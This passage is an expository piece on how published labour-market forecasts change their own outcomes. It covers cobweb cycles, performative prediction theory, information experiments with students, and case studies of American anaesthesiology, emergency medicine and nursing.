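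Suppose that a fraction s of students correctly foresee pay at graduation, while the others look at pay today. The gap is then multiplied in each period by

−(1 − s) × b × d ÷ (1 + s × b × d)

In the growing cycle, where b × d is 1.2, a shortfall of 1,000 leads to a surplus of 1,200 in the next class if no students look ahead. If a quarter look ahead, the surplus is 692. The other three quarters respond to today's high pay with 900 additional entrants, but the students who look ahead see that pay will fall, and 208 fewer of them enter than usual. The surplus is 375 if half look ahead and zero if everyone does. Once at least half of students look ahead, the cycle dies out however strongly pay and enrolment respond to each other.

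A minority of well-informed students can therefore protect the rest, even those who read nothing. But this holds only if the information describes the market at graduation, since a list of today's vacancies would strengthen the cobweb cycle. The information must also account for how other students will respond to it, or it can cause a surplus. And enough students must see it, believe it and be free to change their plans.

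The information must also be right about demand, which is the hardest condition to meet. In *Labor-Market Information and the Choice of Vocational Specialization*, Borghans et al. (1996) tested whether pupils at Dutch junior technical schools anticipated the labour market they would enter. They compared the cobweb model with one in which pupils make full use of available information, and estimated that unanticipated changes caused large mismatches. Better information could remove only the part of a mismatch that someone could predict, and the poor record of detailed demand forecasts suggests that this part is limited.

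### Where the model fits

The cobweb model fits occupations that require long, specific training and whose workers are hard to replace, such as engineering and some medical specialties. Kuehn and Salzman say this is why economists found cycles among engineers but not in most labour markets. The required curriculum delays new supply, and firms that cannot find substitutes raise pay sharply.

Pay barely changes in jobs that people can enter quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* (2015), a careers charity's article that draws on George Borjas's labour economics textbook, explains that a small pay rise is enough to attract workers from other jobs, and that they leave again just as easily. Cycles also die out sooner when training is short. With a product of 0.8 and six months' training, a shortfall of 1,000 shrinks to about 107 after five years. With four years'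 training, it has become a surplus of 800 by then.

Even engineers switch occupations more than the model assumes. In 2013 only 38 percent of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers, according to Kuehn and Salzman. Between a fifth and a quarter of working engineers had degrees in other fields, and nearly 12 percent had no qualification beyond secondary school. When engineers are scarce, employers can fill some jobs with engineering graduates from other occupations or people without engineering degrees, instead of waiting four years for new graduates. The cycle is therefore likely to be weaker for engineers as a whole than for a narrow branch such as petroleum engineering.

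Immigration has a similar effect. The National Academy of Engineering notes that since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers have been able to adjust the number of engineers within a year. If they fill a quarter of every shortage this way and offset a quarter of every surplus by hiring fewer foreigners, a product of 1.2 falls to 0.9, and the cycle shrinks until it disappears instead of growing. Offsetting a surplus may be harder, since visa holders already in the country do not all leave when one begins.

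Long training does not always produce a cycle. Syverson describes a 1977 study of American lawyers by the economist Peter Pashigian, who found that supply adjusted too slowly to overshoot, partly because law schools took time to add places. A shortage of lawyers could therefore last for years without turning into a glut. The cobweb equations also fail where a government fixes pay, as in much of health care, because pay then cannot respond to a shortage or surplus.

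Pay may not be the main influence on how many people train for doctorates in science. Participants at the workshop on Ryoo and Rosen's model observed that research grants create demand for doctoral students to staff projects, whether or not there will be jobs for them afterwards. In the biological sciences, more than 80 percent of new PhDs then took temporary research posts. These researchers can fill permanent jobs quickly when demand rises, so a shortage ends sooner. But grants can keep doctoral enrolment high even when permanent jobs are scarce, and the surplus then lasts longer than the cobweb equations predict.

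## How publishing a forecast changes its outcome

In the cobweb model, students react to today's pay. They can also react to a published forecast, and their reactions can make it self-defeating.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that economic forecasting is impossible because any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). He thought this set social events apart from natural ones; an eclipse happens at the same moment whatever astronomers publish. He also recognised that a single dominant forecaster would influence events more than several competing ones.

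### Can a published forecast come true?

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. They argued that a forecaster who knows how people will react can publish a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that will be right after people have reacted to it. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about election forecasts, which can attract votes to the leading candidate or the trailing one.

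A square graph can illustrate Simon's argument. Possible forecasts run along the bottom and possible outcomes up the side, on the same scale, and a line shows the outcome that each forecast would cause if published. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The line starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point would come true after publication.

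The argument assumes that the outcome lies between fixed limits and that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The first condition is easy to meet because a country has only so many workers. The second can fail when officials act only once a forecast passes a cut-off.

Even when both conditions hold, the line may touch the diagonal more than once, so that more than one forecast is self-consistent. A forecast that a trade will die can be self-fulfilling, but a forecast that the same trade will survive might also come true by attracting apprentices.

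*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy under uncertainty. It found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. The 1954 papers proved only that a self-consistent forecast exists. They did not explain how a forecaster could find it, as Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

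### A surplus of 8,000 workers

Suppose that, if nobody published a forecast, an occupation would have 8,000 more qualified workers than jobs in the target year. Suppose also that each surplus worker in a published forecast deters 0.5 people from entering. This number is the response strength, k. If the agency publishes a surplus of F, the actual surplus is

S = 8,000 − k × F

Publishing a forecast surplus of 8,000 deters 4,000 people, so the actual surplus is 4,000. An evaluator would conclude that the forecast was twice as high as it should have been, although the agency was exactly right about the economy.

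The agency might then forecast a surplus of 4,000 for the next group of students. If conditions are otherwise the same, that deters only 2,000 people, and the surplus is 6,000. The table shows what happens if the agency always publishes the previous outcome as its next forecast. Negative numbers are shortages, and a forecast shortage attracts entrants at the same rate as a forecast surplus deters them.

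| Round | Published (k = 0.5) | Result (k = 0.5) | Published (k = 1.5) | Result (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | −4,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 6,000 | −4,000 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 | −13,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 5,500 | −13,000 | 27,500 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 5,250 | 27,500 | −33,250 |

Setting S equal to F gives the self-consistent forecast:

F = 8,000 ÷ (1 + k)

With a response strength of 0.5, the self-consistent forecast is 5,333, because publishing that number deters 2,667 people and leaves a surplus of 5,333. With a response strength of 1.5, it is 3,200, but the agency never reaches it by this procedure. Each round multiplies the distance from the self-consistent forecast by −k, where k is the response strength, so k has the same role as b × d in the cobweb cycle.

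A more cautious agency could publish a number halfway between its last forecast and the last outcome. With a response strength of 1.5, its forecasts would be 8,000, 2,000, 3,500 and 3,125, quickly approaching 3,200. Forecasts made this way settle on a stable value for any response strength below 3.

An agency that knows the response strength, k, can publish the self-consistent forecast immediately. In the example, it could calculate k from its first two rounds, because lowering the forecast surplus by 4,000 workers made the actual surplus 2,000 larger. In practice, demand also changes between rounds, and the agency would mistake some of that change for a reaction to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that separating the two requires a record of the predictions people received, and that those predictions must have varied in a suitable way. One such way is to vary them at random,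 but few statistical agencies would want to do that.

### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues, including Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, brought the problem into machine learning in 2020. They called a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. When a traffic app shows a road as empty, for example, drivers switch to that road and fill it. On video sites the effect is self-fulfilling, because the site prominently displays the videos it predicts people will watch, which makes people more likely to watch them.

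Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining a model on the newest data, just as the agency publishes the latest outcome. The theory has two standards for the resulting model. A model is performatively stable if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would fit that same data. It is performatively optimal if its error on the data it produces is no larger than any other model's error would be on the data that other model would produce. In the surplus example, 5,333 meets both standards because its error is zero. In general, a model can meet either standard without meeting the other.

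Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the penalty for errors curves around the best model, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the correction the model needs. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. If an agency forecasts a single number and minimises its squared error, γ and β are both 1 and ε is the response strength k, so the condition is that k is below 1.

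*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if the conditions on curvature, smoothness or sensitivity do not hold. Even if it does settle, that may take a very long time. With a response strength of 0.5, four rounds remove more than nine tenths of the initial error, but with 0.9, removing that much takes 22 rounds. If each round lasts as long as a four-year degree, the agency needs 16 years in the first case and 88 in the second.

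Publishing a range instead of a single figure does not avoid the problem. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows that the same quantity determines both whether retraining settles and whether a forecaster can produce ranges with a guaranteed chance of containing the outcome.

When reactions are stronger, a stable model still exists as long as the response has no jumps, but it can be extremely hard to find. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof from the same year that the general problem is PPAD-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient method. This difficulty matters for models with many adjustable parts, but an agency that publishes one number can find a stable forecast by trial and error, as the halfway rule shows.

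### When officials act on a cut-off

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps in the outcome are common in practice, because decision makers often act only when a prediction passes a threshold. Suppose students ignore the forecast of 8,000 surplus workers, but the education ministry will close 5,000 training places if the forecast surplus is above 5,000. Any forecast up to 5,000 leaves a surplus of 8,000, and any higher forecast leaves a surplus of 3,000, so no published forecast can be correct.

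Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing the forecast at random. In this example, the agency could publish 5,000 with 40 percent probability and 5,001 with 60 percent probability. The average surplus would be 5,000, almost exactly the average forecast. But each forecast would miss by about 2,000 or 3,000, so the forecasts would be no use to a student or a ministry.

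His result is more useful for predictions about individuals. It requires only that outcomes lie within limits, and it provides an efficient method. The forecaster adjusts the prediction rule after each observed outcome, then randomly picks one of the rules used along the way. The error falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. A school system that predicts which pupils will drop out can collect thousands of observations in a year, while a national agency with a ten-year horizon may get only one outcome per occupation from each edition.

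### Why an accurate forecast can do harm

The self-consistent forecast of 5,333 is accurate, but it leaves 5,333 people without a job in the occupation. The forecast of 8,000 is off by 4,000 but leaves only 4,000 people without one. To remove the surplus completely, the agency would have to publish a forecast of 16,000, which would be off by 16,000 and would stop working once students learned to discount it. A self-consistent forecast cannot remove the whole surplus, because it would have to be zero, and a forecast of zero would deter nobody.

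*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) argues more generally that accuracy can be a paradoxical goal when predictions determine interventions that influence outcomes. An agency judged only by its errors would have a reason to prefer 5,333 to 8,000.

Perdomo constructed a more extreme case, which can be applied to apprentices. Suppose an apprentice's chance of finishing is almost what the forecaster predicts, because teachers and employers give their time to the apprentices they expect to succeed. The actual chance is one percentage point higher than the prediction for predictions up to 50 percent, and one point lower for predictions above that. A forecaster who predicts about 50 percent for everybody will be right on average, since about half will finish. But the predictions do not help identify who will finish, and their squared error is 0.25, the largest possible in this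 setting.

The most accurate forecaster would give every apprentice either a 0 or a 100 percent chance of finishing. If she predicts 0, one apprentice in a hundred finishes, and if she predicts 100 percent, 99 do. Both predictions have a mean squared error of 0.01, so if she cares only about accuracy, she has no reason to choose the second.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a forecaster can reduce error either by learning the existing pattern better or by steering people towards a pattern that is easier to predict. The apprentice example shows why a forecaster who steers needs a goal besides accuracy.

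An honest compromise would be to publish 8,000 as the surplus if nobody changes their plans, much as the Canadian government did, and to add an estimate of how many people will change them. Students would then know the size of the problem and that others were reacting to it.

### What students believe and say they would do

How much this matters depends on how strongly students react. Many start with badly mistaken beliefs, so accurate information could in principle change many choices. In *The Effect of Labor Market Information on Community College Students' Major Choice* (2018), Baker, Bettinger and colleagues found that students at Californian community colleges, which mostly offer two-year courses, overestimated graduates' salaries by 13 percent on average and underestimated graduates' chances of having a job by almost 25 percent.

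Baker and colleagues surveyed 376 students in 12 classes at two colleges. In one part of the survey, they gave students invented salaries and employment rates for two broad fields of study and asked how likely they would be to choose each field. The salary was either $30,000–35,000 or $75,000–80,000, and the share of graduates with a job was either 35–40 or 85–90 percent, in randomly assigned combinations. A 1 percent higher salary raised the stated probability of choosing business and computing by about 1.4 percent, and of choosing the humanities and social sciences by about 1.8 percent. A 1 percent higher chance of employment raised these probabilities by only 0.2 to 0.6 percent, and the effect was not always statistically significant.

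A forecast of shortage or surplus is mainly information about the chance of getting a job, so these results suggest it would influence students' choices less than news about pay. But the students knew the figures were hypothetical and did not have to act on their answers. Baker and colleagues found that, among students' existing beliefs, expected enjoyment of the courses predicted their choices best, followed by expected grades.

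### What students did when they got the information

Hastings, Neilson and Zimmerman (2015) ran an experiment on real choices in *The Effects of Earnings Disclosure on College Enrollment Decisions*. They worked with the Chilean government, which asked student loan applicants in 2012 to complete an online survey. The 49,166 who did, about 30 percent of all applicants, named up to three degree programmes and estimated what their graduates earned. Randomly selected students then saw the average earnings of past graduates of those programmes, the cost of repaying their loans, and whether similar programmes paid better.

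Students who planned to enter the lowest-paying tenth of programmes overestimated typical graduates' earnings by 139 percent. Even so, the information had a modest effect. Enrolment in the third of programmes with the lowest returns fell by 3.3 percent, and by 4.6 percent among students from poorer schools. Predicted earnings in the programmes students chose rose by 1.4 percent. About as many students went to college as before.

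Hastings and colleagues estimated that information about past pay led students in Chile to give earnings 32 percent more weight, but that strong preferences for particular colleges and subjects limited the effect. Because the information was not a forecast, the result is only indirect evidence about how forecasts affect choices.

*Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages* (de Koning, Dur and Fouarge, 2026) reports an experiment with real forecasts, covering 28,186 pupils aged 13 to 16 at 243 Dutch schools that prepare pupils for vocational training. The pupils used a popular online careers programme, which suggested 20 occupations based on a test of their interests and skills. Each pupil picked five occupations, guessed the job prospects and hourly wages for each, and ranked them. At randomly chosen schools, pupils then saw six-year forecasts of job opportunities from a research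 centre at Maastricht University, on a scale from "very poor" to "very good". Some also saw current wages.

Pupils spent about 14 seconds longer on the exercise if they saw the forecasts, and 24 seconds longer if they saw wages too. When they then ranked the occupations again, 5.7 percent of the control group changed their favourite, compared with up to 7.9 percent of those who received information. According to later education records, informed pupils chose programmes with up to 2.4 percent better job opportunities and 1.4 percent higher wages. Among those who had graduated, the advantage in job opportunities was up to 3.1 percent. The programming cost €2.13 per informed pupil.

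These long-term results leave out many pupils who might have gained most. More than a third of pupils had picked five occupations that all had "reasonable" prospects or worse. The programme was meant to offer them better alternatives, but a programming error also showed forecasts to those in the control group, so de Koning and colleagues excluded these pupils from the analysis of education records. Most pupils who changed study programme stayed within the same sector, which would do little to relieve a shortage in health care, for example.

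Other experiments have had mixed results. De Koning and colleagues report that an Italian study by Ballarino and others reduced enrolment in weak fields by about 2 percentage points, or 12 percent, apparently because some students left higher education rather than switching fields. Bonilla-Mejía and others found no effect on overall enrolment in Colombia, though slightly more students entered highly selective colleges. A Finnish trial by Kerr and others had little effect on choices. Hastings and colleagues think one reason is that Finland regulates the number of places and lacks the unselective programmes that Chilean students left.

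In Conlon's experiment, American students became more likely to choose a field if they received information about it, whatever the information was. If warnings also draw attention in this way, publishing a forecast of surplus could attract some of the students it was meant to deter.

### From changed choices to response strength

The experiments report how many students changed course, so estimating the response per surplus worker in a forecast requires an assumption about the size of the occupation. Suppose that 40,000 people would normally enter the occupation in the surplus example, and that a published surplus of 8,000 deters 3.3 percent of them, as in Chile's lowest-return programmes. The forecast would then deter 1,320 people, a response strength of about 0.17 per surplus worker. The self-consistent forecast would be a surplus of about 6,870, and re-forecasting would settle quickly.

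If only a third of students saw the forecast, the response strength would be about 0.06, and the surplus would differ from 8,000 by less than 500. That difference is far smaller than the usual error in a detailed demand forecast. On this evidence, publishing an ordinary outlook probably changes its accuracy very little.

The result could be different for a small surplus if students react to a label instead of a number. Suppose the forecast surplus is only 1,000, but the agency still rates prospects as "poor" and deters the same 1,320 people. The occupation ends up 320 workers short, and the response strength is 1.32. If the agency then drops the rating, the surplus of 1,000 returns. A rating in words can therefore make the response jump in a way that leaves no self-consistent forecast.

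None of these experiments measured the effect on the labour market. Hastings and colleagues simulated what would happen if every Chilean applicant received the information. Enrolment in the lowest-paying tenth of programmes would fall by 4.6 percent, and enrolment in programmes above the median would rise by just under 2 percent. Those programmes had enough spare places for the additional students. But the simulation assumed that graduates' pay would stay the same. If the additional graduates lowered pay in the occupations they entered, part of the predicted gain would disappear.

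## How much forecast error came from feedback

Evidence from three American professions is less controlled than the Chilean and Dutch experiments, but it covers the labour market itself. Professional bodies published forecasts in 1994 of a surplus of anaesthesiologists and in 2021 of a surplus of emergency physicians, and both times fewer medical students chose the specialty afterwards. In 2000, researchers forecast a severe shortage of nurses, and young people then entered nursing in large numbers.

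### Separating a reaction from a mistake

Suppose an agency forecasts a surplus of 8,000 workers, and the country ends up 1,000 short. Part of the 9,000 error may come from mistakes about demand or about how many workers would leave. Part may come from fewer people entering the occupation for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as falling pay. The forecast was self-defeating only to the extent that it discouraged people from entering.

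An evaluator can isolate the effect of newcomers by putting their actual number into the original calculation and leaving everything else unchanged. BLS's evaluators make the same kind of substitution for industry employment and occupational shares. If the forecast surplus drops from 8,000 to 2,000, the change in entry accounts for 6,000 of the miss, and mistakes about demand and departures account for 3,000.

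The share of the 6,000 that the forecast caused is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same profession without the forecast. The evaluator can check whether entry was already falling before publication, and whether it also fell in similar professions that the forecast did not cover. Neither check is conclusive, because other events that year may also have affected entry. A real surplus also discourages students, as in the cobweb cycle, even if nobody publishes a forecast.

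### Anaesthesiology after 1994

American hospitals recruit most of their junior doctors through the National Resident Matching Program, known as the match, which pairs final-year medical students with training posts called residencies each March. Between 1990 and 1993 anaesthesiology had its most successful years of recruitment ever, and its leaders began to worry about having too many doctors.

In August 1993 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) commissioned a consultancy, Abt Associates, to estimate how many anaesthesiologists the country would need. Abt reported in September 1994, after testing different retirement ages, working hours and divisions of work between doctors and nurse anaesthetists. Alan Grogono, a former head of anaesthesiology at Tulane University, summarised the result in the *ASA Newsletter* (2004). Hospitals were training about 30 percent too many anaesthesiologists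 even on Abt's most optimistic assumptions, and on the most pessimistic they should have trained none for the next 16 years.

The events that followed look like a classic self-defeating forecast. Tremper, in *Faculty & Finances Survey*, a history written for heads of anaesthesiology departments, reports that more than 1,800 residents finished training in 1996, while 143 matched into the specialty that year. By the early 2000s the country was short of roughly 3,000 anaesthesiologists.

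The two figures for 1996 are not comparable. The 143 leaves out doctors whom hospitals recruited outside the match, many of them graduates of foreign medical schools, and Tremper notes that these brought the class up to about 800. Other counts of the match differ slightly. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *The Time for Future Doctors to Enter Anesthesiology Is Now* (1998) gives 170 American graduates for 1996. The collapse was real on every measure, but its size depends on who is counted:

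| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| American graduates choosing the specialty | 950 (1991) | 170 (1996) | 82% |
| American graduates starting anaesthesia training | 1,609 (1992) | 493 (1997) | 69% |
| All doctors in a training class | over 1,800 (finished 1996) | about 800 (recruited 1996) | about 56% |

For the supply of anaesthesiologists, the bottom row matters most.

### What else discouraged anaesthesiologists

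Students had reasons to avoid anaesthesiology before Abt reported. Managed care, in which insurers hold down costs by limiting which doctors and treatments they pay for, was spreading quickly. Simon, Dranove and White (1997), in *The Impact of Managed Care on the Physician Marketplace*, compared states where it grew fast with states where it grew slowly. They grouped anaesthesiologists with radiologists and pathologists because all three see patients mainly on referral, which makes it easy for insurers to cut back their work. From 1985 to 1993, these doctors' median income after inflation rose by 4.14 percent a year in the states where managed care grew slowest and by 0.14 percent a year where it grew fastest.

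A month before Abt did, the Washington Post also reported that managed care was squeezing highly paid specialists. In April 1995 the New York Times ran a front-page story about young specialists' trouble finding jobs. By then the record class of 1991 was finishing its training. The American Society of Anesthesiologists said in 1998 that only some of these doctors had struggled to find the jobs they wanted, but that students had immediately concluded the specialty was in decline. A cobweb cycle would have produced much the same sequence of events.

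The match figures that Simon and colleagues collected make it possible to apply both checks. These are the approximate numbers of posts that American graduates filled:

| | 1989 | 1991 | 1993 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiology | 740 | 940 | 830 | 440 |
| Radiology and pathology | 830 | 920 | 980 | 920 |

Abt's forecast did not start the decline. The number for anaesthesiology had already fallen by 12 percent between 1991 and 1993, before the society commissioned the forecast. In May 1994, four months before the final report appeared, Grogono published an article suggesting that the decline in applicants might be "both necessary and desirable".

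However, the decline then became much steeper. If entry had kept falling at its earlier rate, about 730 American graduates would have matched in 1995 instead of 440. The earlier trend explains about 210 of the 500 places lost since 1991, leaving about 290 to be explained by something else. The same calculation for 1996 leaves about two thirds of the fall unexplained.

Radiology and pathology faced the same insurers, yet their combined numbers barely changed, which suggests that managed care alone did not empty the anaesthesiology programmes. The comparison slightly overstates the forecast's influence, because radiology had a bad year later, filling only 62.6 percent of its posts in 1997, according to a chart from the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2022).

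Grogono, who watched the episode from inside the profession, believes that recruitment would have dropped significantly even without the report, which amplified an existing fear. By his account, hospitals and practices put off hiring because they expected applicants to become even cheaper, which made jobs look scarcer than they were and led residents to leave. More than a fifth of those who began anaesthesia training in 1994 had left by the third year. Medical school deans also passed the warning on to students, and Grogono thinks their influence was slower but much greater in the end.

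So the same forecast was self-fulfilling for a year or two, when employers' caution created an apparent surplus, and self-defeating over the following decade.

### How wrong Abt was about demand

Supply never fell as far as Abt had recommended, so the shortage doesn't prove that students overreacted to a sound forecast. Over the ten years to 2004, hospitals trained an average of 1,360 anaesthesiologists a year, which according to Grogono was more than the highest number in any of Abt's scenarios. The country was still short of anaesthesiologists, so Abt must have underestimated how many it would need or overestimated how much work each would do.

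A rough calculation divides the miss between the two causes. Assume that hospitals would otherwise have kept training 1,800 a year:

| | Anaesthesiologists over ten years |
|---|---|
| Surplus implied by Abt's highest scenario | at least 4,400 |
| Reduction in the number trained | 4,400 |
| Shortage that followed | about 3,000 |

The surplus in the first row is the difference between 1,800 a year and 1,360 a year. Abt's highest scenario was below 1,360, so the true figure is somewhat larger. The forecast missed by 7,400, the gap between a surplus of 4,400 and a shortage of 3,000. The fall in training accounts for at most 60 percent of that miss, and misjudged need for at least 40 percent.

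Only part of the fall in training was a response to the forecast. If the earlier trend explains between a third and two fifths of that fall, as it does for the match, the forecast caused between a third and two fifths of the whole miss. Even this is an overestimate, because it attributes the effect of every newspaper article and job rumour of 1994–96 to Abt's forecast. The calculation also depends heavily on Tremper's estimate of the shortage. If the shortage had been 1,500, the fall in training would account for up to three quarters of the miss.

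The overreaction still did harm. In the same calculation, training 1,800 a year would have left a surplus of about 1,400 anaesthesiologists, a smaller imbalance than the shortage that followed.

### A slow recovery

Students began to return before any official forecast gave them reason to. *Why HMOs, the Federal Government and Hospitals Prefer a Surplus of Physicians* (Psychiatric Times, 1998) reports that the number of final-year American students matching to second-year anaesthesiology posts rose from 173 in 1997 to 270 in 1998. Pelletier‐Bui, Hopson and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the code on the emergency medicine match*, date the recovery in total applicants to 2001, when new data pointed to a large shortage. A forecast of shortage may have helped by then, but the earlier rise among American students suggests that better job prospects had already begun to draw them back.

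By 2000, more than half of newly trained anaesthesiologists had graduated from foreign medical schools. Schubert, Eckhout and colleagues (2012) report in *Status of the Anesthesia Workforce in 2011* that entry around 2011 was the highest in more than a decade but still below its 1993 level. The profession's age profile still reflects the small entering classes of the 1990s. The American Society of Anesthesiologists found that in 2022 there were 36 percent more anaesthesiologists aged 60 to 64 than aged 50 to 54, the group who left medical school in the mid-1990s.

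Anaesthesiologists are scarce again today, mostly for reasons other than a 1994 forecast. *Anesthesiology Residency Matching* attributes the shortage to causes including an ageing population that needs more surgery and a lack of funding for training posts. The division of work between anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists, who do some of the same work, also matters. In *Is There a Shortage of Anesthesia Providers in the United States?*, Daugherty, Fonseca Benito and colleagues (2010) expected a shortage of anaesthesiologists and a surplus of nurse anaesthetists by 2020 under most scenarios.

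### Emergency medicine after 2021

Emergency medicine had been one of the safest specialties for hospitals to recruit into, with fewer than 30 unfilled posts a year for over a decade. In August 2021, Marco, Courtney and colleagues published the American College of Emergency Physicians' workforce study, *The Emergency Medicine Physician Workforce*. They assumed that supply equalled demand in the base year and projected both to 2030. In the scenario they thought most likely, training posts would grow by 2 percent a year, 3 percent of emergency physicians would leave each year, nurse practitioners and physician assistants would handle 20 percent of visits, and visits would be 11 percent higher than in 2018. Under these assumptions, they projected a surplus of 7,845 emergency physicians in 2030.

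Sheng, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Five-Year Trends in Emergency Medicine Match Results and Future Outlook*, give the results of the match on either side of the forecast:

| Year | Applicants | Posts | Unfilled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,323 | 2,665 | 13 |
| 2021 | 3,734 | 2,840 | 14 |
| 2022 | 3,081 | 2,921 | 219 |
| 2023 | 2,765 | 3,010 | 554 |
| 2024 | 3,574 | 3,026 | 135 |
| 2025 | 3,753 | 3,068 | 65 |

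The timing fits a reaction to the forecast, since 2022 was the first match after publication. But the main source of the rise in unfilled posts depends on the starting year. Between 2021 and 2023, hospitals added 170 posts and filled 370 fewer, so the fall in recruits accounts for more than two thirds of the rise. Between 2020 and 2023, they added 345 posts and filled 196 fewer, so the additional posts account for nearly two thirds.

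Gillian Schmitz, a former president of the College, argued that 2021 is the wrong year to start from. The public saw emergency physicians as heroes during the pandemic, and applications reached a record. She pointed out in *Stable or Critical?* (Price, 2023) that applicants in 2023 were 26 percent below that peak but only 8 percent below 2018. Meanwhile, the number of posts had grown far faster than student demand. Pelletier‐Bui and colleagues found that posts increased by 69 percent between 2014 and 2023, partly because osteopathic programmes, which had their own accreditation, joined the main system.

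Some heads of training programmes suspected that recruitment itself was at fault, perhaps because a few strong candidates were taking too many interviews. Pelletier‐Bui and colleagues tested this with data from an interview-scheduling company. Candidates who preferred emergency medicine ranked an average of 18.3 programmes, up from 17.2 before interviews moved online, so there was little sign that they were hoarding interviews. Even if every programme had interviewed every student who preferred emergency medicine in 2023, nearly 400 posts would still have been unfilled.

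The forecast was only one thing deterring students. The pandemic had exhausted emergency department staff. In one survey of physicians, burnout among emergency doctors rose from 47 percent in 2019 to 60 percent in 2021. Patients waited days in corridors for a hospital bed, and companies and investors were taking over more departments. Schmitz nevertheless thought the forecast "really shook" the specialty, as students asked whether they would have a job in five years.

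The profession also reacted to the forecast, more often by accepting it than by challenging it. *Monitoring the Evolving Match Environment in Emergency Medicine 2023* reports a survey in which 37.6 percent of respondents wanted fewer programmes or posts and 12.5 percent wanted to challenge the forecast.

### Why the surplus forecast barely changed supply

Few posts left unfilled on match day stay empty, because students who failed to match elsewhere can take them in a second round a few days later. That round filled about 90 percent of the vacant emergency medicine posts in 2022 and all but 44 of roughly 550 in 2023. If it filled a similar share in 2024 and 2025, fewer than 100 posts stayed empty over the four years.

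That is about 1 percent of the forecast surplus. Counting every post that was empty on match day, including those that students filled days later, would raise the figure only to about 12 percent. The number of posts grew from 2,840 in 2021 to 3,068 in 2025, almost exactly the 2 percent a year that Marco and colleagues had assumed, so their study does not appear to have slowed that growth.

Employers had their own reasons to expand training. Price reports that for-profit hospital companies were opening many of the new programmes. Federal money helps pay for the posts, residents cost less than other staff, and a company can hire the doctors it has trained. A warning of surplus gives these companies little reason to stop, because a surplus makes doctors easier to recruit.

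The mix of doctors entering emergency medicine training changed. The number of final-year students from American MD-granting schools who matched into the specialty fell from 1,765 in 2021 to 1,274 in 2023, and had recovered only to 1,377 by 2025. These students have the widest choice of specialties. Graduates of osteopathic and foreign medical schools took their places, and total applicants in 2025 exceeded the 2021 peak. The official outlook had not improved. Trilliant Health's *Match Day 2024 primary care residency positions continue to go unfilled* gives a projection that the country will have 22.9 percent more emergency physicians than it needs in 2036.

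The forecast will probably turn out wrong because of the rate at which doctors leave, which is unrelated to students. If 4 percent of emergency physicians leave each year instead of 3 percent, the surplus shrinks from 7,845 to about 2,500. That difference of about 5,300 doctors is more than fifty times the number of posts that stayed empty. By the same proportion, a rate of about 4.5 percent would eliminate the surplus. Marco and colleagues used data from before the pandemic, and Schmitz said in 2023 that departures were already well above the rate they had assumed.

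### Nursing after 2000

Nursing is a similar case, except that the forecast was of a shortage. In 2000 the researchers Peter Buerhaus, Douglas Staiger and David Auerbach warned that by 2020 the United States would have about 20 percent fewer nurses than it needed. They followed age groups through their careers. Young women had been choosing nursing less often than women born in the 1950s had, so the workforce was ageing and would stop growing once the older nurses retired.

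Their forecast therefore depended on young people continuing to avoid nursing, but between 2002 and 2009 the number of full-time-equivalent nurses aged 23 to 26 rose 62 percent, from about 102,000 to 165,000. In 2011 the same researchers concluded that if the new generation behaved like earlier ones, the number of nurses would grow about as fast as the population until 2030.

The warning received a great deal of attention, but hospitals in 2000 could tell without a forecast that they were short of nurses. They had many vacancies and raised pay to fill them. In 2002 the health products company Johnson & Johnson began a national campaign to recruit people into nursing. From 2008 the recession made secure jobs more attractive and led some nurses to work longer hours.

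Someone who was 23 to 26 in 2009 and had taken a four-year degree straight from school would have enrolled between 2001 and 2005, well before unemployment rose. The recession can therefore explain why more of them were working, but not why most of them had chosen nursing. Pay and publicity fit the dates better.

The company probably launched its recruitment campaign both because of predictions of a future shortage and because hospitals could not find nurses that year. The campaign helped make the forecast wrong only insofar as the predictions prompted it, since a response to that year's vacancies would have happened anyway. Comparing nursing with another profession can't separate the two motives, because no similar profession had the vacancies without the warnings. Nursing is therefore weaker evidence than anaesthesiology about the effect of publishing a forecast.

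The nursing case is stronger evidence about how errors build up when the number of people entering a profession changes. The additional 63,000 young nurses were only 2 or 3 percent of a workforce of more than two million, far too few to close a gap of 20 percent. The long-range forecast changed so much because the forecasters expected every later class to be larger too, and because each nurse may work for forty years. A forecaster who assumes that newcomers will keep arriving at the old rate repeats the same error for every year of the forecast.

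### Computer science since 2025

Computing may become the next example. In autumn 2025, most of the American university computing departments that answered a Computing Research Association survey reported fewer undergraduates than a year earlier. By then, predictions that AI would write most software had spread widely.

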